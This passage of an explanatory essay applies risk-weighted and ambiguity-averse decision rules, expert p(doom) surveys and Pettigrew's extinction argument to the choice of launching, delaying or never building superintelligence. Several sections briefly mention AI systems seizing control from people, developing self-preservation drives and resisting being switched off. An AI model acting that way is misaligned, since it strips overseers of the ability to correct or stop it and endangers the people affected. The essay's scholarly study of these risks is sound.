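Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and P₂ the probability of getting u₂ or better. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance of something better counts as 1%, and a 99% chance counts as 98%. Music school then scores 0.1 and law school 0.98.

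Buchak argues that many risk functions are reasonable, because nothing shows that it is better to keep a life from going badly than to give it a chance of going superbly. But according to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), she thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, though reasonable, is close to the most caution that reason allows.

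### Why curved utility is not enough

Expected utility could also send the student to law school if she valued success in music a little less. But some cautious choices fit no utility scale. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In Mogensen's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
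| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B guarantees $1 million, and C to D, because both will probably pay nothing and C has the bigger prize. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0. An expected-utility maximiser prefers B to A only if an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more to her than a 10% chance of $5 million, and C to D only if the 11% chance is worth less. No utility scale, however curved, can satisfy both conditions.

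Buchak's rule allows both choices. If $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and r(p) = p², then A scores 0.99 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.02 and D about 0.012.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table leaves out regret. Drawing ticket 100 feels worse under A than under C because the person could have had a sure million, so the two results should have different utilities. This may explain many people's choices about money, but it is less convincing for extinction because nobody would be left to regret the gamble.

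### The worked choice with risk aversion

Suppose utopia is worth 10 and r(p) = p². The calculation for Launch starts from 0, the value of extinction. Launch has a 90% chance of leaving people with at least the present world, which adds 0.81 × 1, and a 30% chance of utopia, which adds 0.09 × 9, or another 0.81. The total is 1.62.

| Risk function | Launch | Delay | Never | Highest extinction risk at which Launch beats Never |
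|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 3.6 | 3.76 | 1 | 75% |
| p² | 1.62 | 1.77 | 1 | 29% |
| p³ | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1 | 9% |

Launch falls below Never only in the last row, where the person cares seven times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. That is more caution than Buchak considers reasonable. At her suggested limit, a function of the same form (roughly p^2.6) puts the value of Launch at about 1.16, and a person using it would accept an extinction risk of up to about 15%. So to prefer Never to Launch on these grounds, a person within Buchak's limit would have to value utopia at less than 10 or estimate a higher risk.

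Delay comes first in every row. It offers a better chance than Launch of both keeping at least the present world and reaching utopia, so no risk function can rank Launch above it. Risk aversion matters more when one option is likelier to keep at least the present world and the other is likelier to reach utopia. In the earlier variation where ten years of safety work slightly lowered the overall chance of utopia, an expected-utility maximiser switched to Launch once utopia was worth more than about 45. With the risk function p², the switch comes at about 136, so a valuable enough utopia can still outweigh the extra extinction risk.

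The assumption that Never is perfectly safe raises its score. With p³, a 1% chance of catastrophe lowers an otherwise certain option's score by about 3%. If Never carried that risk, it would score 0.970, just below Launch's 0.972. Someone who uses strong risk aversion to argue for a permanent ban therefore needs good evidence about the dangers of a world without superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument from longer lives still holds up fairly well under this kind of caution. If we treat 40 years and 1,400 years as fixed amounts, his highest acceptable extinction risk falls from 97% to 83% with p² and to 69% with p³.

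Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter most in large, one-off gambles, since cautious and bold people will usually make the same choices over a long series of small bets. People who accept the same probabilities and values could therefore permanently disagree about a launch.

### When survival is the gamble

A future could be worse than extinction if most people in it suffered so much that their lives were not worth living. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth +10 and a 40% chance of one worth −10, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is +2. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted utility is −10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8, so the risk-averse person prefers extinction, even though a good future is more likely than a bad one. She would prefer survival only if the chance of a good future were above about 71%.

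Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) applies this to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that the future goes well. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures utility in units of one year of extraordinarily happy life for one person.

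| Future | Utility | Probability if she keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures contain ten billion people for a billion years. In the miserable one, a small ruling group might have enslaved almost everyone else. A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

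Expected utility strongly favours the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion happy years of life on average. But under moderate risk aversion, with r(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, keeping the money ranks second, and the Happy Future Fund ranks last. A birdwatcher with the same attitude to risk would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none the same as seeing about 35 for certain.

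The ranking reverses because the risk function shrinks small chances of very good outcomes. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but with p^1.5 its weight is about three in 100 million, while the miserable future's weight is about 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and the extra misery counts for more than the extra happiness.

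Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It also holds if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future twice as good, though at p^1.5 it fails if they make it three times as good. The result depends much more on the probability of misery. If that were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, and nothing else changed, the Happy Future Fund would come first again, even with p². Nobody has evidence that could tell those two probabilities apart, so the model is a poor basis for choosing a charity. But it does show that a longtermist can't ignore miserable futures just because happy ones seem far more likely.

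One possible reply is that most people want humanity to continue, and that satisfying this wish has value in itself. Pettigrew thinks they want this only if humanity's future is good on balance. A miserable future would then disappoint them as well as harm its inhabitants, so taking their wishes into account makes that future even worse.

He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism and does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. He hopes readers will leave their giving unchanged but think harder about risk. He writes of the overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." In a shorter version for a general audience, Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), he counts himself among those who think people have no duty to use their money to hasten extinction and who must therefore find the mistake in the argument.

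### Choosing for other people

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a story about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to go on to the summit or turn back, and she has no time to ask the others. If she falls, she will drag them down with her. The hikers value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

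Buchak has a stricter principle for choosing on behalf of one other person. The chooser should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance, where knowing that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy it, even if many prefer vanilla. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a danger, knowing that most people would accept it isn't a good enough reason to expose someone to it.

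Pettigrew considers Buchak's principle too strict. It rules out a risk if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. In a group, the most cautious member could block almost anything, yet he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would reject them. He proposes averaging people's risk functions and giving the cautious ones more weight. He also limits the principle to choices that could harm someone, so a traveller may book a holiday that will be either good or wonderful, even if her cautious companion would prefer one that is certain to be very good.

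Most people seem to be risk-averse, so Pettigrew concludes that even a donor who likes risk might have to favour the Quiet End Foundation. Buchak, by contrast, argued in a 2019 lecture that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today, and that their health should come before raising the chance of a wonderful distant future, according to *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew's first draft of the paper. Her ranking fits a view on which extinction is the outcome to avoid.

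Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that people should defer to others' risk attitudes, except when acting as legal proxies or elected representatives. If a risk attitude is only someone's judgement about how to pursue her goals, others can't learn from it what is good for her. They also think the leader has a simpler reason to turn back, which is that she should not expose the other hikers to serious harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

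Neither view makes it easier to justify an early launch. An elected government falls under Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's exception, so it has reason to consider how much risk its citizens would accept. A private laboratory has no electoral mandate, but it would expose billions of people to a danger they had not agreed to.

### People who may never exist

Future people's attitudes to risk are harder to include, because a decision today can change those attitudes as well as who is born. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh adapt the non-identity problem to show this. A woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up hating risk. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, she has chosen wrongly by that child's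 standard, because the first child's attitude counts against the gamble she took and the second's counts in favour of the gamble she passed up.

A similar problem arises for humanity's future. In his first draft, Pettigrew considers that people may have evolved to dislike risk because resources were scarce, and might lose this aversion after a long period of plenty. He replies that the people who enjoyed such a future would be the lucky ones, and that the attitudes of those who would suffer in a bad future deserve more weight. This is a reason to favour caution, but it doesn't explain how to combine the wishes of people who could never all exist together.

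Mogensen argues that no known method can do this acceptably. The problem arises even when everyone is sure to exist. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew describes a choice on behalf of Asa and Bea. They can each have 2 units of welfare for sure, or the stock market can determine which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both are risk-averse and prefer the sure 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so a planner who applies any risk function to the total will choose it against their wishes.

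Pettigrew accepts this. He says the planner must justify to Asa and Bea the attitude to risk she uses, and that total welfare then determines the choice. Mogensen is not convinced that this shows them respect. In his example, two policies always produce the same total welfare, but both people prefer the same policy. A planner who looks only at the total may choose the other one, and she couldn't justify that by a gain in total welfare.

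An alternative is to work out each person's risk-weighted score and then combine the scores. This respects what Asa and Bea want, but it works only for people who exist in every possible outcome. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the outcome where it dies out. Mogensen argues that her welfare there is not zero, because a person who never exists has no welfare, just as she has no height. He also tests a method that scores each possible population separately before combining the results. With this method, adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56, although the change harms nobody.

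Mogensen thinks it would be reasonable to respect the risk attitudes only of people who are certain to exist, and to leave the rest to a more impersonal part of ethics. Respect for risk attitudes would then be largely irrelevant to the distant future, and this would remove the support for Pettigrew's claim that even donors who like risk should favour extinction. It would still matter for a launch of superintelligence, which threatens eight billion people who already exist and have their own risk attitudes.

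### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Even a very risk-averse person has an alternative to choosing between extinction and a dangerous future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarian rule, war and factory farming. Lowering the probability of a miserable future by a given amount is always better when that probability shifts to a good or middling future than when it shifts to extinction. Such work also helps people alive today.

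Trying to hasten extinction might even raise the risk of misery. Humanity could end voluntarily only if everyone stopped having children, which is very unlikely. Other routes include war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and rushed AI development, and all could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, an advanced AI might take control from people without killing them.

Pettigrew's calculations partly support this reply. When both charities spend some of their money on improving any surviving future, the Happy Future Fund soon ranks first at p^1.5. With greater risk aversion, much more of the effort has to go into improving the future. The reply weakens the case for acting to end humanity, but if nobody could reduce the risk of misery, a sufficiently risk-averse person would still consider survival a bad gamble.

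### Plans that change halfway

Critics also object that rules like Buchak's can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² chooses B, the sure million, in the Allais example and then learns that her ticket is one of the last eleven. Gamble A would now give her ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which scores 1.65, so she would pay to swap her million for it. If she had drawn one of the first 89 tickets, A and B would have paid the same. She therefore chose B knowing that she would want A in every case where the choice made a difference.

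Cautious choices made separately can also lead to a worse total. In Pettigrew's first draft, a birdwatcher named Sheila plans two trips. On each she can either see 49 new species for sure or gamble on seeing 100 or none. The first gamble succeeds only if the winter migration hasn't started, and the second only if it has. If she judges each trip separately, she plays safe twice and sees 98 species, whereas taking both gambles would have given her exactly 100.

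Pettigrew replies that she should look ahead. If she knows about both trips, she can predict that after taking the first gamble she will also want the second, so she will choose the pair that gives her 100. If she doesn't know about the second trip, she has made no mistake, since expected-utility maximisers also make pairs of choices that look bad in hindsight when they learn something between the two. This is a good answer for one person planning her own choices, but governments find it harder to predict or control what their successors will do.

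The worked example can produce the same conflict. Suppose a government with r(p) = p³ could fund safety research that has an even chance of success. If the research succeeded, the extinction risk of a launch would fall to 5%; if it failed, nobody would launch. Ignoring any danger during the wait, the plan to launch only after success scores 0.96 and a permanent ban scores 1, so the government prefers the ban. But if it funds the research anyway and the research succeeds, launching scores 1.14, and it will want to lift the ban. Other countries could not rely on its promise to keep the ban unless something besides its own preferences held it to that promise.

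Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that risk aversion, though meant to express caution, can count against keeping a useful option open. They imagine two planets with a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather go extinct, which is worth 0. It can do so now, leaving the other planet's gamble in place, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores worse because, although it halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, it cuts utopia's weight from 49% to 12% and dystopia's only from 51% to 28%.

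### Extinction as the worst outcome, and worse

If extinction is the worst outcome, risk aversion favours lowering extinction risk and counts against Launch. The possibility of a miserable future complicates this. Suppose that after either Launch or Delay, 5% of surviving worlds are miserable and worth −10, and that these take the place of worlds like the present one. Both options still have far higher expected utility than Never, at about 3.1 for Launch and 3.2 for Delay. With p², Launch scores 0.66, Delay 0.76 and Never 1. A fairly small chance of misery is therefore enough to make a moderately risk-averse person give up superintelligence, if doing so keeps the present world safe.

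With the risk function p², Launch ranks above Delay when more than about 18% of surviving worlds are miserable, because Launch is more likely to end in extinction. For an expected-utility maximiser, the threshold is about 36%. Never still ranks above both, so the result supports launching early only if someone is sure to launch anyway.

The ranking also depends on what the ten years of safety work achieve. If 20% of worlds that survive an immediate launch are miserable, and the work halves the extinction risk and lowers this share to 19%, Delay ranks higher again. A laboratory that fears permanent tyranny or mass suffering therefore has reason to spend part of any delay on preventing them. If it worked only on keeping people alive, it could make the launch worse by its own standards than an immediate one.

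## Experts who disagree about the odds: ambiguity aversion

Buchak's rule allows a person to be cautious when she knows the odds. But suppose a minister is deciding whether to license the launch of a superintelligence, and her advisers disagree about the odds. One puts the risk of extinction near zero and another puts it near certainty. This uncertainty about the probabilities is called ambiguity. Economists have devised decision rules that use a whole range of estimates, so she doesn't have to pick one.

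### Estimates from near zero to 99.99%

People who work on AI use "p(doom)" for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several of these estimates. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

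Reporters tend to quote people with striking opinions, so surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general think. In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

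The survey is now three years old, and researchers have since seen AI prove famous conjectures. Newer studies mostly ask about something other than extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this size:

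| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so these experts presumably consider extinction less likely than such a catastrophe.

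Another study reports much higher odds of catastrophe, but it defines the term more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see the group's results in between. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, explains that financial losses above $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so a bad year of cyberattacks could qualify.

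O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. They think the 2023 survey presented researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and obscured their uncertainty. Their own survey, from mid-2024, has 4,260 responses. When they asked what worried researchers most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This corrects the impression that the field talks of little besides existential risk, but it doesn't contradict a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher can believe that estimate and still worry more about the misinformation she sees every day.

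### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3.

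The least worried experts also knew least about the arguments. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which could also explain the link. Only a tenth of those he contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from the fellowship where he worked. The two clusters are plausible, but their sizes are weak evidence of how common each view is in the field.

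More discussion may not bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

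Newcomers change their estimates much more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of a Harvard audience taken before and after Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin raised counterarguments during the event, which lasted about an hour. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, so its level of concern can't be generalized to other people. But the shift suggests that a minister's own estimate might depend on whom she met most recently.

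A minister who relied on chatbots for the odds would wrongly conclude that experts agree. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating an average of published human estimates, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

The surveys show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible and that most of them don't expect doom. They can't establish that the true risk is near the median estimate. If experts disagree because they imagine two different kinds of machine, averaging one camp's 1% with the other's 95% gives 48%, which neither camp believes.

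### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people react to unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 if she names a colour and then draws a ball of that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

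No probabilities fit these preferences. If she prefers the known urn whether she is betting on red or on black, she must think that the chance of drawing red from the other urn is below 50%, and that the chance of drawing black from it is too. But one of the two colours is certain to come up, so the chances have to add up to 100%.

The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that she can remove the ambiguity herself. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, she has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever is in it, so paying extra for the known urn seems odd. A defender of ambiguity aversion can reply that once the coin has landed, she holds a bet on one particular colour and faces the same ambiguity as before.

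Another practical reason to be wary of unknown odds is that the person offering the bet may know them. A laboratory that applies for a licence has seen its own test results and wants to launch. This makes caution sensible, but an expected-utility maximiser can also allow for it by raising her estimate of the risk when the applicant is reluctant to share data.

### Three rules applied to the worked choice

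Suppose the minister's advisers give estimates of Launch's extinction risk that range from 1% to 95%. The rest of the worked choice stays the same, so survival is worth 4 on average. Launch's expected utility is then 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 on the most optimistic estimate and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 on the most pessimistic.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision maker should calculate each option's expected utility under every probability in the range and judge the option by the lowest result. Launch gets 0.2 and Never gets 1, so Never wins. Their rule is less extreme than maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes regardless of probability. If the advisers' estimates stopped at 50%, Launch would score 2 and beat Never.

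Delay's score depends on what the minister believes about the ten years of safety work. If the work is sure to halve the risk, the worst case is a launch risk of 47.5%, and Delay scores 0.99 × 0.525 × 4 ≈ 2.08, well above Never. If the work might achieve nothing, the worst case is still a launch risk of 95%, and Delay scores about 0.2, slightly below Launch because of the 1% danger during the wait.

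A less gloomy rule, based on work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets a weight of α, Launch scores

0.2α + 3.96(1 − α)

This falls below 1 when α is more than about 0.79, so a minister prefers Launch to Never as long as she gives the worst case less than about 79% of the weight. If waiting is certain to halve the risk, however, she prefers Launch to Delay only if she gives the worst case less than about 1% of the weight.

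Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a smooth rule in 2005 that counts every estimate in the range. The decision maker gives each estimate a weight according to how plausible she finds it, and calculates the option's expected utility under each. Before averaging these results, she passes them through a curve that flattens as they rise, so bad results count for more. If the curve is a logarithm and the two extreme estimates get equal weight, Launch's score converts back to

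√(0.2 × 3.96) ≈ 0.89

That is below the 1 for Never, although Launch's average expected utility is 2.08. The table also shows the results under the other rules, and the mixture uses equal weights.

| Option | Worst estimate | Best estimate | Equal mixture | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.2 | 3.96 | 2.08 | 0.89 |
| Delay, if waiting surely halves the risk | 2.08 | 3.94 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
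| Delay, if waiting may achieve nothing | 0.2 | 3.94 | 2.07 | 0.88 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smooth result depends on where the minister sets the zero point of her utility scale. An expected-utility maximiser can add 1 to every utility without changing any decision, because the zero point is arbitrary. If the minister does this and keeps the logarithm, Launch scores 2.44 and Never scores 2, so her preference reverses. A curve is therefore meaningful only for a particular utility scale, and she would have to work out the curve's shape from her own choices between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds. Few people have stable preferences about such bets when the stakes are human survival.

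For the choice between Launch and Delay, the advisers' disagreement matters less than it appears from the table. If ten years of work halves the risk, Delay has a higher expected utility than Launch at any starting risk above about 2%. Hinton, Irving and Yampolskiy would therefore all give the minister the same advice, and she can follow it without a theory of ambiguity. She does need to find out whether the work would succeed, which the big surveys don't cover.

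### Who sets the range

Under a rule based on the worst estimate, whoever chooses which estimates to include has great power over the decision. With these utilities, Launch beats Never only if the highest estimate is below 75%. Answers to the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%. If the minister uses all of them, Launch scores 0. If she drops the top and bottom 5% as outliers, the highest estimate is 70%, so Launch scores 1.2 and beats Never. Dropping outliers is ordinary statistical practice, but in this case it determines whether she gives up superintelligence permanently.

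A laboratory that wants a licence therefore has a reason to keep pessimists off the advisory panel, and a campaigner for a ban needs to get only one adviser as pessimistic as Yampolskiy onto it. The smooth rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the rule uses a logarithm, giving about 15% of the weight to Yampolskiy's 99.99% and 85% to an adviser who says 1% is enough to rank Launch below Never. An expected-utility maximiser would need to give Yampolskiy about 75%.

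Florian Mudekereza's *Robust Social Planning* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites Jones's model of growth and extinction, suggests that the problem is more general. Mudekereza studies a planner who must combine the beliefs and tastes of many people and fears that all their beliefs may be wrong. He proves that if she is a utilitarian and wants protection against error, she adopts one person's beliefs instead of blending everyone's. A blend would have to change with each policy under consideration, which makes it too sensitive to be robust. She can combine beliefs only if people differ in their tastes and share some of their beliefs.

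Similarly, the minister who judges Launch by the 95% estimate has consulted everyone and then followed one adviser. Experts may still share some common ground, since 77% of Field's sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Experts might therefore find it easier to agree on what to do than on the odds.

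*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for building the range. They think nobody can list the events that AI might cause, let alone give their probabilities. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The American government already does part of this for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed.

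Keeping the two teams apart should help, since an author who has worked on a frightening story for months may come to believe it. Having to supply the details can also expose a weak story. But underwriters are good at pricing damage that resembles earlier damage, and they usually have a reason to be accurate because they lose money when they get a price wrong. That incentive is missing for extinction, since no insurer would be around to pay out. The method looks better suited to an engineered pandemic or a power grid failure than to the 1% and 95% estimates that trouble the minister.

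### Information that makes matters worse

More evidence normally helps a decision maker, or at worst makes no difference. But someone who judges each option by the least favorable probability can reasonably want to avoid more evidence.

Suppose all the advisers agree on a 50% extinction risk. Launch scores 2 and beats Never. An engineer offers a free safety test, but nobody knows how reliable it is, only that its chance of giving the right verdict is between 10% and 90%. If the system passes, the risk is between 10% (if the test is nearly always right) and 90% (if it is nearly always wrong). If the system fails, the range is the same. Either way, Launch's worst score is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the minister chooses Never.

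She knows before the test that seeing the result will lead her to switch from an option she now values at 2 to one she now values at 1, so she should pay the engineer not to show it to her. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the test as likely to be wrong as right would ignore it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that this kind of behaviour counts against ambiguity aversion as a standard of rational choice.

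Defenders have two main answers. The minister could plan in advance, notice that the best plan ignores the test, and stick to it, but then she would have to launch when doing so violates her own rule. Or she could follow a method developed by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which widens the original range until her plans stay consistent. She would then have to treat the agreed 50% as if it were anywhere from 10% to 90%, merely because somebody was about to run a test. Neither answer is attractive. Still, the example gives her good reason to spend money on finding out how well safety tests work before relying on them, because a test is worth having here if she knows that it is right more than 75% of the time.

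### Uncertain benefits and an uncertain present

So far only the extinction risk has been ambiguous, but the chance that a surviving world reaches utopia is just as hard to estimate. If the lowest estimate of that chance is zero, Launch ranks below Never even when everyone agrees that the extinction risk is 1%. In the worst case, the minister takes that risk with no chance of utopia, so Launch scores 0.99 and Never scores 1.

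Never wins so easily because the example treats it as perfectly safe. Suppose instead that its chance of catastrophe, for example from nuclear war, might be as high as 2%, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. Never's worst score is then 0.98, and Launch wins again. If a one-percentage-point change in the risk of nuclear war can reverse the decision on whether to build superintelligence, using the rule requires more precise estimates than anyone has.

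With the original range of 1% to 95%, Never must be riskier before Launch becomes the better choice. If the minister judges each option by its worst probability, Never stays ahead unless its own risk of catastrophe might exceed 80%. Under the smooth rule, if the minister gives equal weight to a safe present and a dangerous one, Launch comes out ahead once the dangerous one has more than about a 21% chance of catastrophe. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. That leaves roughly five percentage points for everything else, and the experts were counting disasters that most people would survive. On these figures, fear of other dangers is a poor reason for an ambiguity-averse minister to hurry.

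### Dividing a budget between uncertain projects

Ambiguity aversion has clearer implications when a person can divide her resources. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to split a donation between charities, whereas a donor who maximises expected good should usually give everything to the most promising one.

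Suppose the minister has £100 million for safety research. One programme will work only if superintelligence resembles today's language models, and another only if it doesn't. The advisers put the chance that it will anywhere between 10% and 90%. If she spends everything on one programme, the chance that it does any good may be as low as 10%. If she splits the money equally, half of it is certain to be useful. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the resemblance 60% likely would spend everything on the first programme, as long as each pound did as much good as the last.

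Buchak also compares an organisation that is certain to do a little good with one that has a small or unknown probability of doing a great deal. An ambiguity-averse donor leans towards the certain good. Whether this favours malaria nets over AI safety depends on where the ambiguity lies. Research that is sure to remove a tenth of the extinction risk does most good if the pessimists are right. It raises Launch's expected utility from 0.2 to 0.58 on the 95% estimate, but only from 3.96 to 3.964 on the 1% estimate. A donor who focuses on the worst estimate should therefore value such research highly, as insurance. But if the research might achieve nothing, its worst case is wasted money, and she would prefer to buy nets.

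### Good enough in most models

Engineers who plan reservoirs and flood defences often face forecasts that they can't reduce to one set of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts test each policy against many models of the future and look for a policy that does acceptably well in as many of them as possible, even if it is the best in none. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine this rule, known as robust satisficing, in *Tough Enough?* (2022).

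To see how it operates in the worked choice, suppose there are seven estimates of Launch's extinction risk (1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% and 95%) and that waiting halves each of them. The table gives the number of estimates on which each option's expected utility reaches a given standard.

| Standard | Launch | Delay | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| At least 2 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
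| At least 3 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Delay does well under this rule, which doesn't require an agreed probability. Mogensen and Thorstad ask, however, whether the rule is plausible only because it tacitly relies on probabilities. Counting models makes sense if each deserves about the same weight, which is close to saying that they are equally likely. Anyone who dislikes Launch can lower its record at the lowest standard from six out of seven to six out of ten by replacing the single estimate of 95% with four (80%, 85%, 90% and 95%).

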